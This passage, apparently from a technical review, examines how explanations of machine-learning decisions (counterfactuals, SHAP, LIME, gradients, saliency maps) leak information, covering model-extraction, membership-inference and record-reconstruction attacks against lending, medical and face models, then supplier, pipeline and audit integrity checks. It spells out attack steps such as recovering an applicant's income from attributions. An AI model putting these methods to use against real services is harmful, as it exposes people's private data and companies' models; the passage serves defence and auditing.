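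Both attacks train an approximate copy, but *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy decision trees and random forests exactly. A decision tree divides the input space into boxes by applying thresholds to one feature at a time. The attacker starts with the whole space as one box, requests the decision at its centre, and asks for the closest counterfactual inside the box. Suppose the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on that feature. The attacker cuts the box there and repeats the process on both parts. When a box contains no counterfactual, every input inside it gets the same decision. After finishing every box, the attacker has a functionally equivalent copy and knows that it is complete.

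In their experiments, Khouna and colleagues needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an earlier exact attack on single trees. The worst case is much less favourable to the attacker. If the model has sᵢ thresholds on feature i, their bound simplifies to 2(s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1 queries. That is 511 queries for three thresholds on each of four features, and more than two million for three on each of ten. Their experiments on random forests used only one dataset, with five features.

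The attack also requires a service that finds the closest counterfactual within any limits the caller sets on each feature. An ordinary lender would not offer this. A tool that let applicants set such limits to exclude changes they couldn't make would come closer.

More exact counterfactuals do not help every attacker. Khouna and colleagues also tested two other attacks, DualCF and one by Aïvodji and colleagues, and both produced worse copies with exact counterfactuals than with DiCE's approximate ones. The approximate counterfactuals were more varied and were not all next to the decision boundary, which is useful when training a copy.

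### Feature attributions and surrogates

A SHAP attribution reveals a linear model's weights after two requests, as the lender example showed. With other models, an attacker can use attributions to choose the next query. Oksuz and colleagues' earlier attack, AUTOLYCUS, does this using only a label and a LIME or SHAP explanation. The attacker submits a record, sees which features mattered most, and changes those features to explore the nearby decision boundary. He then trains a copy of the model on the collected records and labels.

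The AUTOLYCUS paper tests its attack on six datasets, mostly with simple models. For a logistic regression on breast cancer data, 100 queries produced a copy very similar to the original. It is unclear how many queries the explanations saved, because the earlier attack used for comparison has no reported query count for that dataset. If the service had returned exact scores, the attacker could have solved for the weights of any logistic regression with fewer than 99 features in under 100 queries. AUTOLYCUS therefore matters most for services that give an explanation but withhold the score.

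AUTOLYCUS failed on images when LIME and SHAP scored individual pixels. Changing one important pixel rarely changes what a picture shows, so the attributions gave the attacker little help in choosing the next query. The failure may be due more to how the attack used the explanations than to the explanations themselves. Quan and colleagues got one of their best results from LIME on MNIST images, where they used LIME's local models to help train the copy instead of to choose queries. AUTOLYCUS also had more trouble copying complex trees, because the attacker needed more varied data to reach all their branches.

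A global surrogate is already an approximate copy of the model, so a caller who has it doesn't need to extract one. The owner can measure the surrogate's fidelity before publishing it and decide whether to disclose that much about the model.

### Explanations the attacker derives himself

If a service withholds gradients but returns detailed scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time, as in the linear case. Each gradient takes 21 requests for a 20-feature loan application, 785 for an MNIST image and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. Milli and colleagues proved that their exact attack on two-layer networks still works with estimated gradients, but needs about d times as many requests, where d is the number of features. Withholding gradients therefore protects an image model much better than a model with 20 features. Rounded scores make the estimates less reliable,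 especially for neural networks, where the attacker can change each feature only slightly.

Yan and colleagues tested attacker-generated explanations in XaMEA, an attack that trains a copy of the target model on both predictions and explanations. Some versions were aimed at targets that did not offer explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that attacker-generated explanations still gave an advantage, though a smaller one than explanations from the target.

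An explanation that an attacker computes from a model's predictions contains no information about the model beyond those predictions, so it can improve the attacker's copy only by helping them make better use of answers they already have. To measure the marginal leakage of an explanation endpoint, an owner should therefore compare an attacker who uses the endpoint with one who derives their own explanations within the same query budget. Comparing with an attacker who ignores explanations will make the endpoint look more dangerous than it is.

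### How good is the evidence?

The best-controlled experiments are on gradients and image explanations. Milli and colleagues kept the network design and image pool fixed, and changed only what the copy learned from. Quan and colleagues made a similar comparison, as did Yan and colleagues in the matched experiment described earlier. Oksuz and colleagues judge that the MEGEX experiments also matched the two attacks closely.

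The evidence on tabular data, which a lender would use, is less well controlled. Aïvodji and colleagues' baseline seems to have failed, and AUTOLYCUS has no matching query count for its best-known result. Khouna and colleagues compared their attack with PathFinding, which receives an identifier for the part of the tree that handled each input instead of counterfactuals. They showed convincingly that an attacker can recover a whole tree from a counterfactual service, but not how many queries the same attacker would need without counterfactuals.

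Linear models and logistic regressions are fairly clearly the easiest to copy, since simple algebra recovers them from gradients, attributions or scores. Trees are also easy to copy if the service returns exact counterfactuals for regions the caller chooses. Large neural networks are harder. Milli and colleagues found smaller query savings on them, and MEGEX needed millions of queries. An organisation that chooses a simple model because it is easy to explain should therefore expect it to be easy to copy.

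How well these attacks would work on deployed services is much less certain. Milli, Aïvodji, Quan, Miura, Khouna and their colleagues all attacked models they had trained themselves on public datasets. Their attackers could generally submit any input and receive complete, precise answers from a model that stayed the same. A lender, by contrast, might verify an applicant's income, return only four reasons and refit the model every month. Each of these would make copying harder, but none of the five teams measured by how much.

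A copy can also score high on fidelity by agreeing with the original on typical applicants, yet miss branches of a tree that few of them reach. Khouna and colleagues therefore measured fidelity on 3,000 points spread evenly across the input space as well as on ordinary test records. The ordinary records are the better test of whether an attacker could run a competing service, but the evenly spread points better show whether the attacker has recovered the whole rule, including the parts that apply to unusual applicants.

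An owner could settle much of this uncertainty by attacking its own endpoint and measuring how much extra information the explanations leak at a range of query budgets. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the full curve of fidelity against number of queries, because the final figure alone might not show whether the explanations reduced the attacker's queries by ten or by several million.

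## What can explanations reveal about people's data?

Explanations can harm people as well as the company whose model is copied. They can reveal whose records were in the training data or let an attacker reconstruct the record being explained. For an ordinary lender, the evidence of danger is stronger for current applicants than for the past borrowers in its training data.

### Clues in the explanation itself

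Membership inference works because models usually fit their training records better than new ones. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) trained networks on Texas hospital records. The networks classified 98% of those records correctly but only 52% of new ones. An attacker who knows the correct answer for a record can check how confidently the model gives it, as a clue to whether the record was in the training data.

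An explanation can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model tends to classify them with high confidence, and small changes to their features barely affect its output. The derivatives of the output with respect to those features are therefore close to zero. A new record is more likely to be near the boundary, where some of the derivatives are large. The attacker measures the spread of the derivatives, (g₁ − ḡ)² + … + (gₙ − ḡ)², where ḡ is their mean, and guesses "member" if the spread is below a threshold. To choose the threshold, he trains shadow models on similar data, so he knows which records were used to train each one.

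In *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026) report that the attack did slightly better than guessing on the hospital records and a set of shopping histories, with a best accuracy of 60% compared with 50%. It failed on images because gradients vary so much from one picture to another. It also failed on census records and diabetes patients, where the models did about as well on new records as on the ones they were trained on.

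The risk also seems to depend on the number of features. On artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between gradient size and membership with up to about 100 features, and a clear one between 1,000 and 10,000. The hospital records had 6,170 features. A lender whose model uses 20 features is probably at little risk from this attack.

Even where the attack worked, the explanation may have added nothing. Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker given the prediction, the explanation and the model's error on the record did no better than one given only the most useful of the three. Gradients are therefore most likely to help an attacker when the service withholds its scores.

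Attacks using LIME and SmoothGrad explanations did no better than guessing. The LIME test was small because the explanations took long to compute. On the shopping data, the gradient attack also failed in a test this small, so the LIME attack's failure there is only weak evidence that LIME is safe.

### Why average accuracy misleads

An attack's average accuracy does not show whether it can identify anyone with confidence. Suppose an attack recognises 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses about everyone else. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, it would be right 50.25% of the time. That is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the attacker would know for certain that the people in that 1% were in the training data.

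Researchers therefore increasingly report an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it catches) at a fixed low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags). The false-positive rate matters because most people on a realistic list of suspects were not in the training data. For example, an attacker might have the names of 10,000 people, of whom only 100 took part in the medical study used to train the model.

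| Attack | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 60% of members and 60% of others | 60 | 3,960 | 1.5% |
| Catches 5.13% of members, wrongly flags 1% of others | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| Catches 3% of members, wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 3 | 10 | 23% |

The attack that finds the fewest members is also the one whose flags are most likely to be correct. In most experiments, half the candidates are members, which makes every attack look more convincing. With that split, the flags in the table would be correct 60%, 84% and 97% of the time.

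### Distance to the counterfactual

A counterfactual gives the attacker a more direct estimate of how far a record is from the decision boundary. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) measured the distance between each record and its counterfactual and guessed that records with large distances were in the training data. This attack takes one request per person and requires neither the record's correct label nor the model's score.

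A more careful version accounts for people who are far from the boundary whether or not the model was trained on their records. The attacker trains shadow models on other people's records and gets the target's counterfactual from each one, to estimate how far away it would usually be if the target were not in the training data. He then checks whether the distance from the real model is unusual.

The attack worked best on a 23-feature dataset of home-equity borrowers, where it identified 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, about five times as many as guessing would. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, was 0.679, against 0.5 for guessing. With two other counterfactual explainers on the same data, it identified between 1.4% and 3.7% of members. On census and diabetes records, the AUC was within about 0.01 of 0.5.

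In the best result, members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were to theirs, the opposite of what the attack assumes, so Pawelczyk and colleagues had to reverse the test. They suggest the cause was the explainer, which used a generative model to build realistic counterfactuals. Generative models tend to produce records that resemble their training data. If they are right, much of the leak came from the explainer, and an owner who checked only the prediction model for overfitting would miss it. An attacker would also need to know which way to run the test, but could find out by practising on shadow models.

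In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect for a model that used brainwave (EEG) recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. Counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. Recall rose by the same amount, but precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose only from 70% to 71%.

These figures are hard to interpret. When the model had strong differential privacy and the attacker had no counterfactuals, the attacker's accuracy on the same data fell to 26%, so reversing every answer would have given 74%. The most likely reason is that the test had far more people from one group than the other. If so, 77% may be little better than giving everyone the same answer. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't report a true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, which would have helped to settle this. Their experiment is a reason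 to test counterfactual services, but it doesn't show that 77% of people are identifiable.

### Robustness under guided changes

In *Please Tell Me More*, Liu, Wu and colleagues began by repeating the older kind of attack on image classifiers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker with only the model's predictions identified 0.5% of members on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With explanations as well, the attacker identified between 0.3% and 0.6%, depending on the method, so the explanations made essentially no difference.

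Their own attack uses the explanation to choose which parts of an image to alter. The attacker replaces the most important pixels with a blend of their neighbours, a few at a time, and records the model's confidence after each step. He then repeats the process starting from the least important pixels. Replacing the important pixels generally lowers confidence more for training images than for other images, so the shapes of the two confidence curves help indicate whether an image was in the training set. The attacker trains a separate attack model to make this prediction, using curves from a shadow model.

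Oksuz and colleagues report that, in a representative test on CIFAR-100, the attack identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.93. Explanations account for only part of this performance, because the attack also did much better than older ones when Liu and colleagues chose which parts of the image to damage by dividing it into segments instead of using explanations.

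SmoothGrad and LIME did not help the attacker in earlier experiments by Shokri and colleagues, but both did here. *DeepLeak* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a method is safe. It describes a stronger attack on a broad range of explanation methods at their default settings. Oksuz and colleagues report that it covered 15 methods and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks, though this is a relative increase and may start from a low base. More usefully for an owner, two properties of an explanation predicted leakage better than the method's name did: sensitivity, or how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and sparsity, or how few features receive any weight.

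Some people are also much more exposed than others. Ma and colleagues, whose work is covered in the review by Oksuz and colleagues, attacked only the records they judged easiest to recognise. Their attacker saw labels without scores and could send at most 500 requests. They achieved high precision on these records by leaving out the rest. An average success rate across all records can therefore understate the risk to someone with an unusual medical or credit history.

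### Explanations that contain training records

Some explainers reveal training data directly, for example by showing the training records that most influenced a prediction. Shokri and colleagues found that when they queried such an explainer with a training record, it often returned that same record, which confirms that the record was in the training set. By choosing each query to avoid records they had already seen, they recovered almost the whole training set when the data had many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk.

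Müssener and colleagues compared attacks on several kinds of explanation, using census and heart-disease records with decision trees, random forests and neural networks. One target was DiCE, a counterfactual tool, which they set to return only training records. A model owner might choose this setting to keep counterfactuals realistic, but each counterfactual then reveals a real person's record.

The same setting allows membership inference. The attacker requests counterfactuals for the target's record, then counterfactuals for those. If the target's record comes back, the attacker concludes that it was in the training data. This was more than 60% accurate in every test. The attacker was right every time when the explainer returned the nearest training records, because a training record is its own nearest neighbour.

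Charts can leak whole records too. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has one line for each training record, showing how the model's output changes as one feature varies. Suppose one patient's line in the age plot reaches an output of 0.37 only at age 52, and her line in the blood-pressure plot reaches it only at 140. If 0.37 is the only output that appears on her line in every plot, it must be the model's prediction for her actual record, so she is 52 and has a blood pressure of 140. The attacker has to know which lines belong to the same patient. Müssener and colleagues recovered many records this way from neural networks, few from random forests and none from decision trees, whose outputs were all 0 or 1.

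Their attack on SHAP was highly accurate in every test, but the attacker had a SHAP dependence plot for each feature as well as the target's attributions. Each plot shows every training record's value and attribution for that feature, and the attacker looked for points that matched the target's attributions in every plot. This is a good reason not to publish exact dependence plots of training data, but it is weak evidence about the risk from an endpoint that only returns attributions for the caller's own input. The abstract lists LIME among the methods compared, but the experiments include no LIME results.

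### Rebuilding the record being explained

An attacker who obtains a loan applicant's explanation may want to learn what the applicant told the lender, rather than whether the applicant was in the training data. If the model is linear, the attacker can recover each answer by dividing its attribution by the feature's weight and adding the feature's background average, as in the stolen-letter example.

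Suppose the weight on income is 0.02 per £1,000, the average income is £40,000 and her attribution for income is 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by 0.02 gives 15, so she earns £15,000 more than the average, or £55,000.

Dividing by the weight also magnifies any error in the attribution. If the lender rounded the attribution to one decimal place, its true value is between 0.25 and 0.35, so her income is between £52,500 and £57,500. For a feature with a tenth of the weight, the range would be ten times as wide. The attacker therefore learns most about the features with the greatest effect on the decision, which are also the ones it is most important to explain.

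Toma and Kikuchi's proof covers linear regression. They also attacked other models by searching for an input whose Shapley values matched the reported ones. Oksuz and colleagues note that the results depended on both the model and the search method.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tried to do the same with commercial explanation tools and more complicated models. One of their attackers has records similar to the target's, perhaps because he works for a rival bank. He sends them to the service and uses the Shapley values it returns to train a small network that turns Shapley values back into records. He then runs the target's Shapley values through the network. With 100 requests and every feature scaled from 0 to 1, the reconstructed values were wrong by about 0.10 on average.

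Their other attacker has no such data and sends random inputs. To estimate the target's income, he selects the inputs whose income attributions are closest to hers and averages their incomes. If those incomes are too far apart, he gives up on that feature. With 100 requests on four of the datasets, he could estimate between 28% and 95% of features, depending on the data and the model. Luo and colleagues report an average error of about 0.14 for this attack. Neural networks were generally easier to attack than random forests and boosted trees, and both attacks worked best on the features that mattered most to the model.

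The weaker attacker succeeds because many models behave roughly like a sum of separate curves, one for each feature (in a linear model, these are straight lines). A feature's Shapley value is then the height of its curve at the person's value minus the height at the reference value. If the curve for income rises steadily, a given height corresponds to one income. If it is nearly flat, many incomes fit, and the attacker learns little.

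An average error of 0.10 means little unless we know how well the attacker could have done by guessing. On census records, the Shapley attack's error was 0.077, compared with 0.193 for picking values at random from the real distribution. Always guessing the median is a stronger baseline, but its error is at least half that of random picking, or about 0.097 here, so the attack still beats it. The same attack on LIME had an error of 0.188, almost the same as random picking, so it revealed very little. Luo and colleagues point out that a version designed for LIME might do better.

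The experiments used the live services of Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and a local copy of IBM's toolkit. The researchers trained the models themselves on public data. The experiments therefore show that commercial explainers return enough information for the attack, but not how well it would work on a lender's own model.

### Faces and hidden attributes

A saliency map has the same layout as the picture it explains, so it can reveal the picture's outlines. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a model that recognises emotions from faces in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*. A company might use such a model to detect drowsy drivers, and a driver might want an explanation to dispute the result. The attacker obtains the driver's prediction and saliency map from a breach, an intercepted message or a social-media post. Using their own images, the attacker trains a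 network to reconstruct faces from predictions and saliency maps, then applies it to the driver's.

The reconstructions made from predictions alone were poor and looked much alike for different people, because an emotion score contains no information about where someone's eyes are. Adding a saliency map made them significantly better, especially when the network kept the map's two-dimensional layout. Using maps for several emotions improved them further. A service that explains why it did not choose each of the other answers therefore reveals more about the person.

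Measures of picture quality can overstate or understate this harm. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a reconstruction may score well because it gets the background right, while a blurry face may still be recognisable. A better test is whether someone can identify the person.

An attacker may want only one fact, such as a person's race or sex. Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to infer such attributes from explanations. Across four datasets and four types of model, explanations revealed more than predictions did. They still leaked the attribute when the model's owner had removed it from both the inputs and the training data, because other features acted as proxies for it. For example, occupation and working hours can indicate sex.

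How much an explanation appears to reveal also depends on what the attack is compared with. If 85% of applicants belong to one group, an attacker can be right 85% of the time by always naming that group. An attacker who already has an applicant's other details could also infer her sex directly from them. Duddu and Boutet's comparison with predictions is most relevant to an attacker who has stolen a report that omits those details.

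### Why explanations are personal data

The attacks on applicants and drivers work even if the model has not memorised anyone's data. If the lender had trained its linear model entirely on invented records, the applicant's attribution of 0.3 would still reveal her income of £55,000.

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An explanation of a decision about a named applicant fits that definition even if it omits every figure she submitted. Many explanations include those figures. Luo and colleagues note that the demonstrations for IBM's toolkit and the SHAP library display a person's values beside the attributions, so anyone who steals the explanation can read the values directly. Google's demonstration showed only the attributions, but sharing these is less safe than it appears.

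A lender that deletes an application but keeps its attributions may still have a record of the applicant's income. An engineer who forwards 200 explanations to a supplier to investigate a fault may in effect be forwarding 200 applications. Luo and colleagues argue that people should have the right to have their explanations forgotten, as well as the right to receive them.

Removing names from a file of explanations may not make it anonymous. Müssener and colleagues found that a person's set of SHAP values was nearly unique. Someone who knew a loan applicant's details could submit them to the same model, get the same SHAP values and search the file for the matching row. They would then learn whatever else the lender had stored in that row, such as whether the applicant later missed a payment.

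## What if the supplier, the pipeline or the auditor is the risk?

Query budgets and rounded attributions limit what a caller can learn, but they do little against someone who works behind the endpoint. A supplier may have written the explainer, and perhaps the model too. An attacker who controls the automated pipeline that builds and releases each version can replace either one. An auditor may have permission to read the weights and the training data. Any of them could leak information. The supplier or the attacker can also make explanations wrong. A lender, for example, might send out wrong reasons for its decisions for months without noticing, because the decisions themselves would look normal.

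### The supplier

A lender that buys a model often knows less about it than the company that sold it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes a company that deploys someone else's model as a typical "grey-box" investigator, who has the logs and configuration but not the weights or training data. If an applicant complains that her explanation makes no sense, the lender can look up what the system sent her but may be unable to find out why the system produced it.

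A supplied explainer puts secrecy at risk because it handles every application it explains. Integrity is a less familiar worry but matters as much, because a supplied model can give reassuring explanations that do not match its decisions. The lender might pass these on in good faith, so it needs a way to check its supplier. But *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bank has an incentive to give a declined applicant reasons she cannot contest, because the real ones might help her prove discrimination in court. The applicant therefore needs a way to check the lender.

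The lender can start by running the supplier's explainer on its own servers with no outgoing connection, so the supplier never sees a loan application. This keeps the applications confidential but doesn't protect the integrity of the explanations, because the same code produces the same explanations wherever it runs. Each update still comes from outside and needs the same checks as the original.

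The lender can check integrity by recomputing a sample of explanations with separately written software. A linear model needs only one short formula per feature. For other models, the lender can run an independent version of the same method with the same background data and settings. A mismatch suggests a fault in one of the two explainers. A match shows that the supplier applied the method correctly, but not that the explanations describe the model's decisions well, because both explainers rely on the same model.

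It takes less work to check that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, but this detects far fewer faults. If a faulty explainer moved −0.10 from missed payments to income, the total would stay the same and the check would pass.

The lender should compare explanations with the model's decisions on live traffic. If, according to a counterfactual explanation, an applicant would be approved with a card balance of £1,900 and a loan of £8,000, the lender can submit that application and check whether the model approves it. If the attributions rank missed payments as the most important factor, the lender can submit copies of the application with fewer missed payments and measure how much the score rises. These tests should start from real applications and take the same route as customers' requests. A supplier's demonstration on its own test cases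 is much weaker evidence.

This comparison is harder for outsiders. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor, or a group of customers, who can pool decisions and explanations but cannot see the model. The paper treats a local explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within a region around the applicant. The explanation's error is the share of people in that region for whom the rule and the model disagree. To estimate it, the auditor needs to observe several people in the same region, and the paper proves that smaller regions require more data.

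Suppose there are 20 independent features, and an explanation should hold for anyone in the same half of the population as the applicant on every feature. That region includes about one person in a million (2²⁰). A consumer group that pooled 100,000 explanations would have roughly a 9% chance of finding at least one other person in a given applicant's region.

The lender is better placed than the auditors in the proof, because it can invent applications inside the region while they receive random cases. The proof also doesn't cover SHAP, which defines neither a region nor a simple rule for the auditor to test. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that an explanation can match nearby decisions and still mislead, so passing their test is necessary but not sufficient. They conclude that complicated models need an auditor with more access.

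### Choosing among true explanations

An explanation can also mislead by omission. A declined applicant might get approved if she borrowed less, earned more or cleared her card balance, and a provider with something to hide can choose which of these to tell her. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor could detect such a choice. It uses census records to compare an ordinary search for counterfactuals with one that could not change sensitive features such as sex.

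They repeated the comparison 100 times with different random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices. In 25 of the comparisons, the restricted search produced counterfactuals that changed fewer features on average, which is normally a sign of quality. An auditor who looked only at quality scores would therefore have had little chance of telling the two searches apart.

Full access to the code and settings helped only when there were enough cases to check. In one example, the first ten explanations were all consistent with the provider's declared rule, but eight of the first 100 were worse than that rule should have produced.

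The restriction may be innocent, since a lender has good reason not to suggest that an applicant change her sex. The provider could give applicants the restricted search and auditors the unrestricted one. Hinns and colleagues advise providers to disclose their settings, random seeds and computing budget, and want policy to constrain the choice of seeds, for example by requiring providers to declare them in advance. They think this will work better than looking for suspicious explanations afterwards. Even so, an auditor who exactly reproduces a declared run learns only that the provider could have produced the explanation that way. The provider may have tried many other runs without disclosing them.

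### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A loan applicant can't recompute the explanation she receives because she doesn't have the lender's model. ExpProof, designed by Yadav and colleagues, lets her check it anyway. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it then sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the lender computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights, while keeping those weights private.

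LIME relies on randomly altered copies of the application, and a dishonest lender could try to pick copies that suit it. In ExpProof, the lender and the applicant each contribute a random number, and their sum determines the copies. The lender then proves what the model returned for each copy. For the regression that follows, the lender proves only that the result is close enough to the best possible one, which takes less work than proving every step.

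Yadav and colleagues tested this on three financial and census datasets with 14 to 23 features, using 300 altered copies per explanation. On a 64-processor server, each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to create and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes. A variant that explains the nearest point on the decision boundary took 4.85 minutes. At 1.5 minutes each, one server could prove 960 explanations a day, which is practical for a lender that replies by letter.

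However, the neural networks in these tests had only about 500 to 700 parameters. Larger models would need more computation, because each proof has to cover the model's output on every altered copy. The system also required rounding the weights, which reduced accuracy by about 1%.

ExpProof stops a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still supply a model whose explanations mislead even when the explainer works correctly. They suggest adding a proof of how the developer trained the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes such proofs, which cover every training step, from those that take less computation and certify a single property of the training, such as whether the developer added the noise that differential privacy requires.

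Proofs of training are still slow to produce. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step of training a small component added to a language model takes about 17 seconds. At that rate, one machine would take about 47 hours to prove 10,000 steps in turn, and combining the proofs would take about nine more minutes on four graphics processors. The combined proof shows that the supplier followed its declared procedure, but someone still has to judge whether that procedure was acceptable.

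Other researchers have worked on proofs for explanations that score training records. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes how a checker with limited computing power can test scores from a party it does not trust. The number of times the checker must retrain the model grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error it will tolerate, so halving the error quadruples the retrainings. The number does not grow with the size of the training set. A regulator could do this for a small model, but an applicant could not. *ZK-Value* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify Shapley-type scores for training records that the provider has committed to.

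Trusted hardware avoids the work of creating a proof for each explanation. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory so even the operating system cannot read it. The processor can also sign a report identifying the code inside, a process called remote attestation. A supplier could run its model in such an environment on the lender's servers without revealing the weights to the lender or receiving any applications.

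*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that this evidence is only as reliable as the hardware, the list of approved code and the manufacturer's attestation system. The signed report identifies the code but does not show that it is trustworthy, so someone has to inspect the code first. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell trusted environments, but their main services for hosted AI models do not offer attested execution through their APIs. A lender could therefore use the technology now if it runs its own small model, but not if it calls a hosted model through those services.

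### The pipeline

Explanations can be wrong even if the supplier is honest and the model never changes, because they also depend on several files and settings that the pipeline controls.

| What the explanation depends on | What could go wrong | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The explainer uses last month's model while a new one makes the decisions | Require the same version number in both |
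| Background data | A scheduled job replaces the reference records with a different group of people | Compare feature averages with the previous release |
| Feature order | The attribution for missed payments appears beside "years at current address" | Test invented applicants who are unusual in only one feature |
| Explainer version | An update changes a default setting | Fix the version and retest before updating |
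| Cache of stored answers | An applicant receives an old explanation, or someone else's | Match both the applicant's full record and the release number |
| Settings | Fewer samples make the attributions less reliable | Include the settings in the release approval |

Some of these faults affect every applicant without changing any decisions. Faults in the background data are the clearest example. Suppose the lender's linear model subtracts 0.06 from the score for each missed payment. The declined applicant from the earlier example has three missed payments and scores 0.41, below the threshold of 0.50. Someone then replaces the background data with records from people who have missed more payments, leaving the other averages the same.

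| | Original background | Changed background |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of missed payments | 1 | 2.5 |
| Attribution for missed payments | −0.06 × (3 − 1) = −0.12 | −0.06 × (3 − 2.5) = −0.03 |
| Sum of all 20 attributions | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Average score | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Applicant's score | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Decision | Declined | Declined |

In both columns, the attributions correctly add up to the difference between her score and the average. But suppose the lender's letter lists the four features that lowered her score most, and the next four after missed payments are −0.08, −0.06, −0.05 and −0.04. Changing the background then moves missed payments from first to fifth, so the letter no longer lists them.

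She could miss out on the loan because of this. If the three missed payments belonged to someone else with a similar name, correcting the record would raise her score by 0.18 to 0.59, and the lender would approve her. But if the letter did not mention the missed payments, she would have no reason to ask for the correction.

An attacker might change the background data to hide a feature's influence, but the change could also happen by accident, such as when a monthly job starts drawing the data only from declined applicants. The new attributions would still be mathematically correct. However, they would explain why the applicant scored below other declined applicants, when she probably wants to know why she scored below applicants in general. So the lender has to decide which comparison it intends and treat any change to the background data as a change to the explanations.

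### Signing and testing releases

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. Hashes catch accidental changes well, but an attacker who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can defeat them. A digital signature is harder to defeat because creating one requires a secret key. If the pipeline holds that key, however, an attacker who takes over the pipeline can sign anything, so the lender should keep the key elsewhere and require a person to approve each release.

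The lender should sign one list containing the hashes of the weights, background data, feature order, explainer and settings. If it signed each file separately, someone could combine this month's model with last year's background data and every signature would still be valid. The service can check the list when it starts and attach the release number to every explanation, so the lender can tell which applicants received a faulty explanation.

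An outside party may also want assurance that the lender has not changed these files since the last review. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a provider can commit to a model or its training data without revealing either. The lender could commit to its background data in the same way and let a regulator check the commitment later.

Signatures show that the approved files are in use, but those files may be faulty. The lender therefore also needs regression tests, which compare a new release with known results from the old one. It could store scores and attributions for 50 invented applicants, then recompute both before each release and again on the live service. This test would immediately catch the change in the example above, because the attributions would shift while the scores stayed the same.

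Monthly refitting complicates the comparison, because a new model should give somewhat different attributions. The lender could set a tolerance and have someone review any applicant whose main reasons change while the decision does not. It should also fix the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues found that changing the seed often affected counterfactuals more than barring changes to sensitive features did, so a test with varying seeds could easily miss such a restriction.

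None of these tests would reveal that an attacker had altered the training data before the lender stored its expected results, because those results would already reflect the tampering. Independent review of the first release therefore matters more than review of any later one.

### How much access does an auditor need?

An auditor checks the lender on behalf of people who cannot check it themselves. Unlike restrictions on an ordinary caller, restrictions on an auditor weaken that check.

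*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone reveal too little. A model has too many possible inputs to test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. With gradients and weights, an auditor can search directly for inputs that make the model fail and examine how it processes information.

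Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. These help the auditor trace a problem to its source. In the background-data example, an auditor who saw the release records could find the cause in minutes, while one who could only send queries might never suspect it.

This argument applies especially to explanations. Methods that rely only on queries can misidentify what caused a decision, and developers can manipulate them. An auditor who receives only the endpoint's explanations has to rely on the lender's own account of its model.

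Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that query access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. It gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a necessary minimum can still be insufficient for some audits. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, but the paper leaves audits with incorrect explanations to future work.

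The newest evidence suggests that the right level of access depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. In one set of simulations, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models. Access to the model's internal layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power to use them.

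In another set, the auditor tried to detect developers who had substituted the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only decisions did no better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.50), however many queries it made. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

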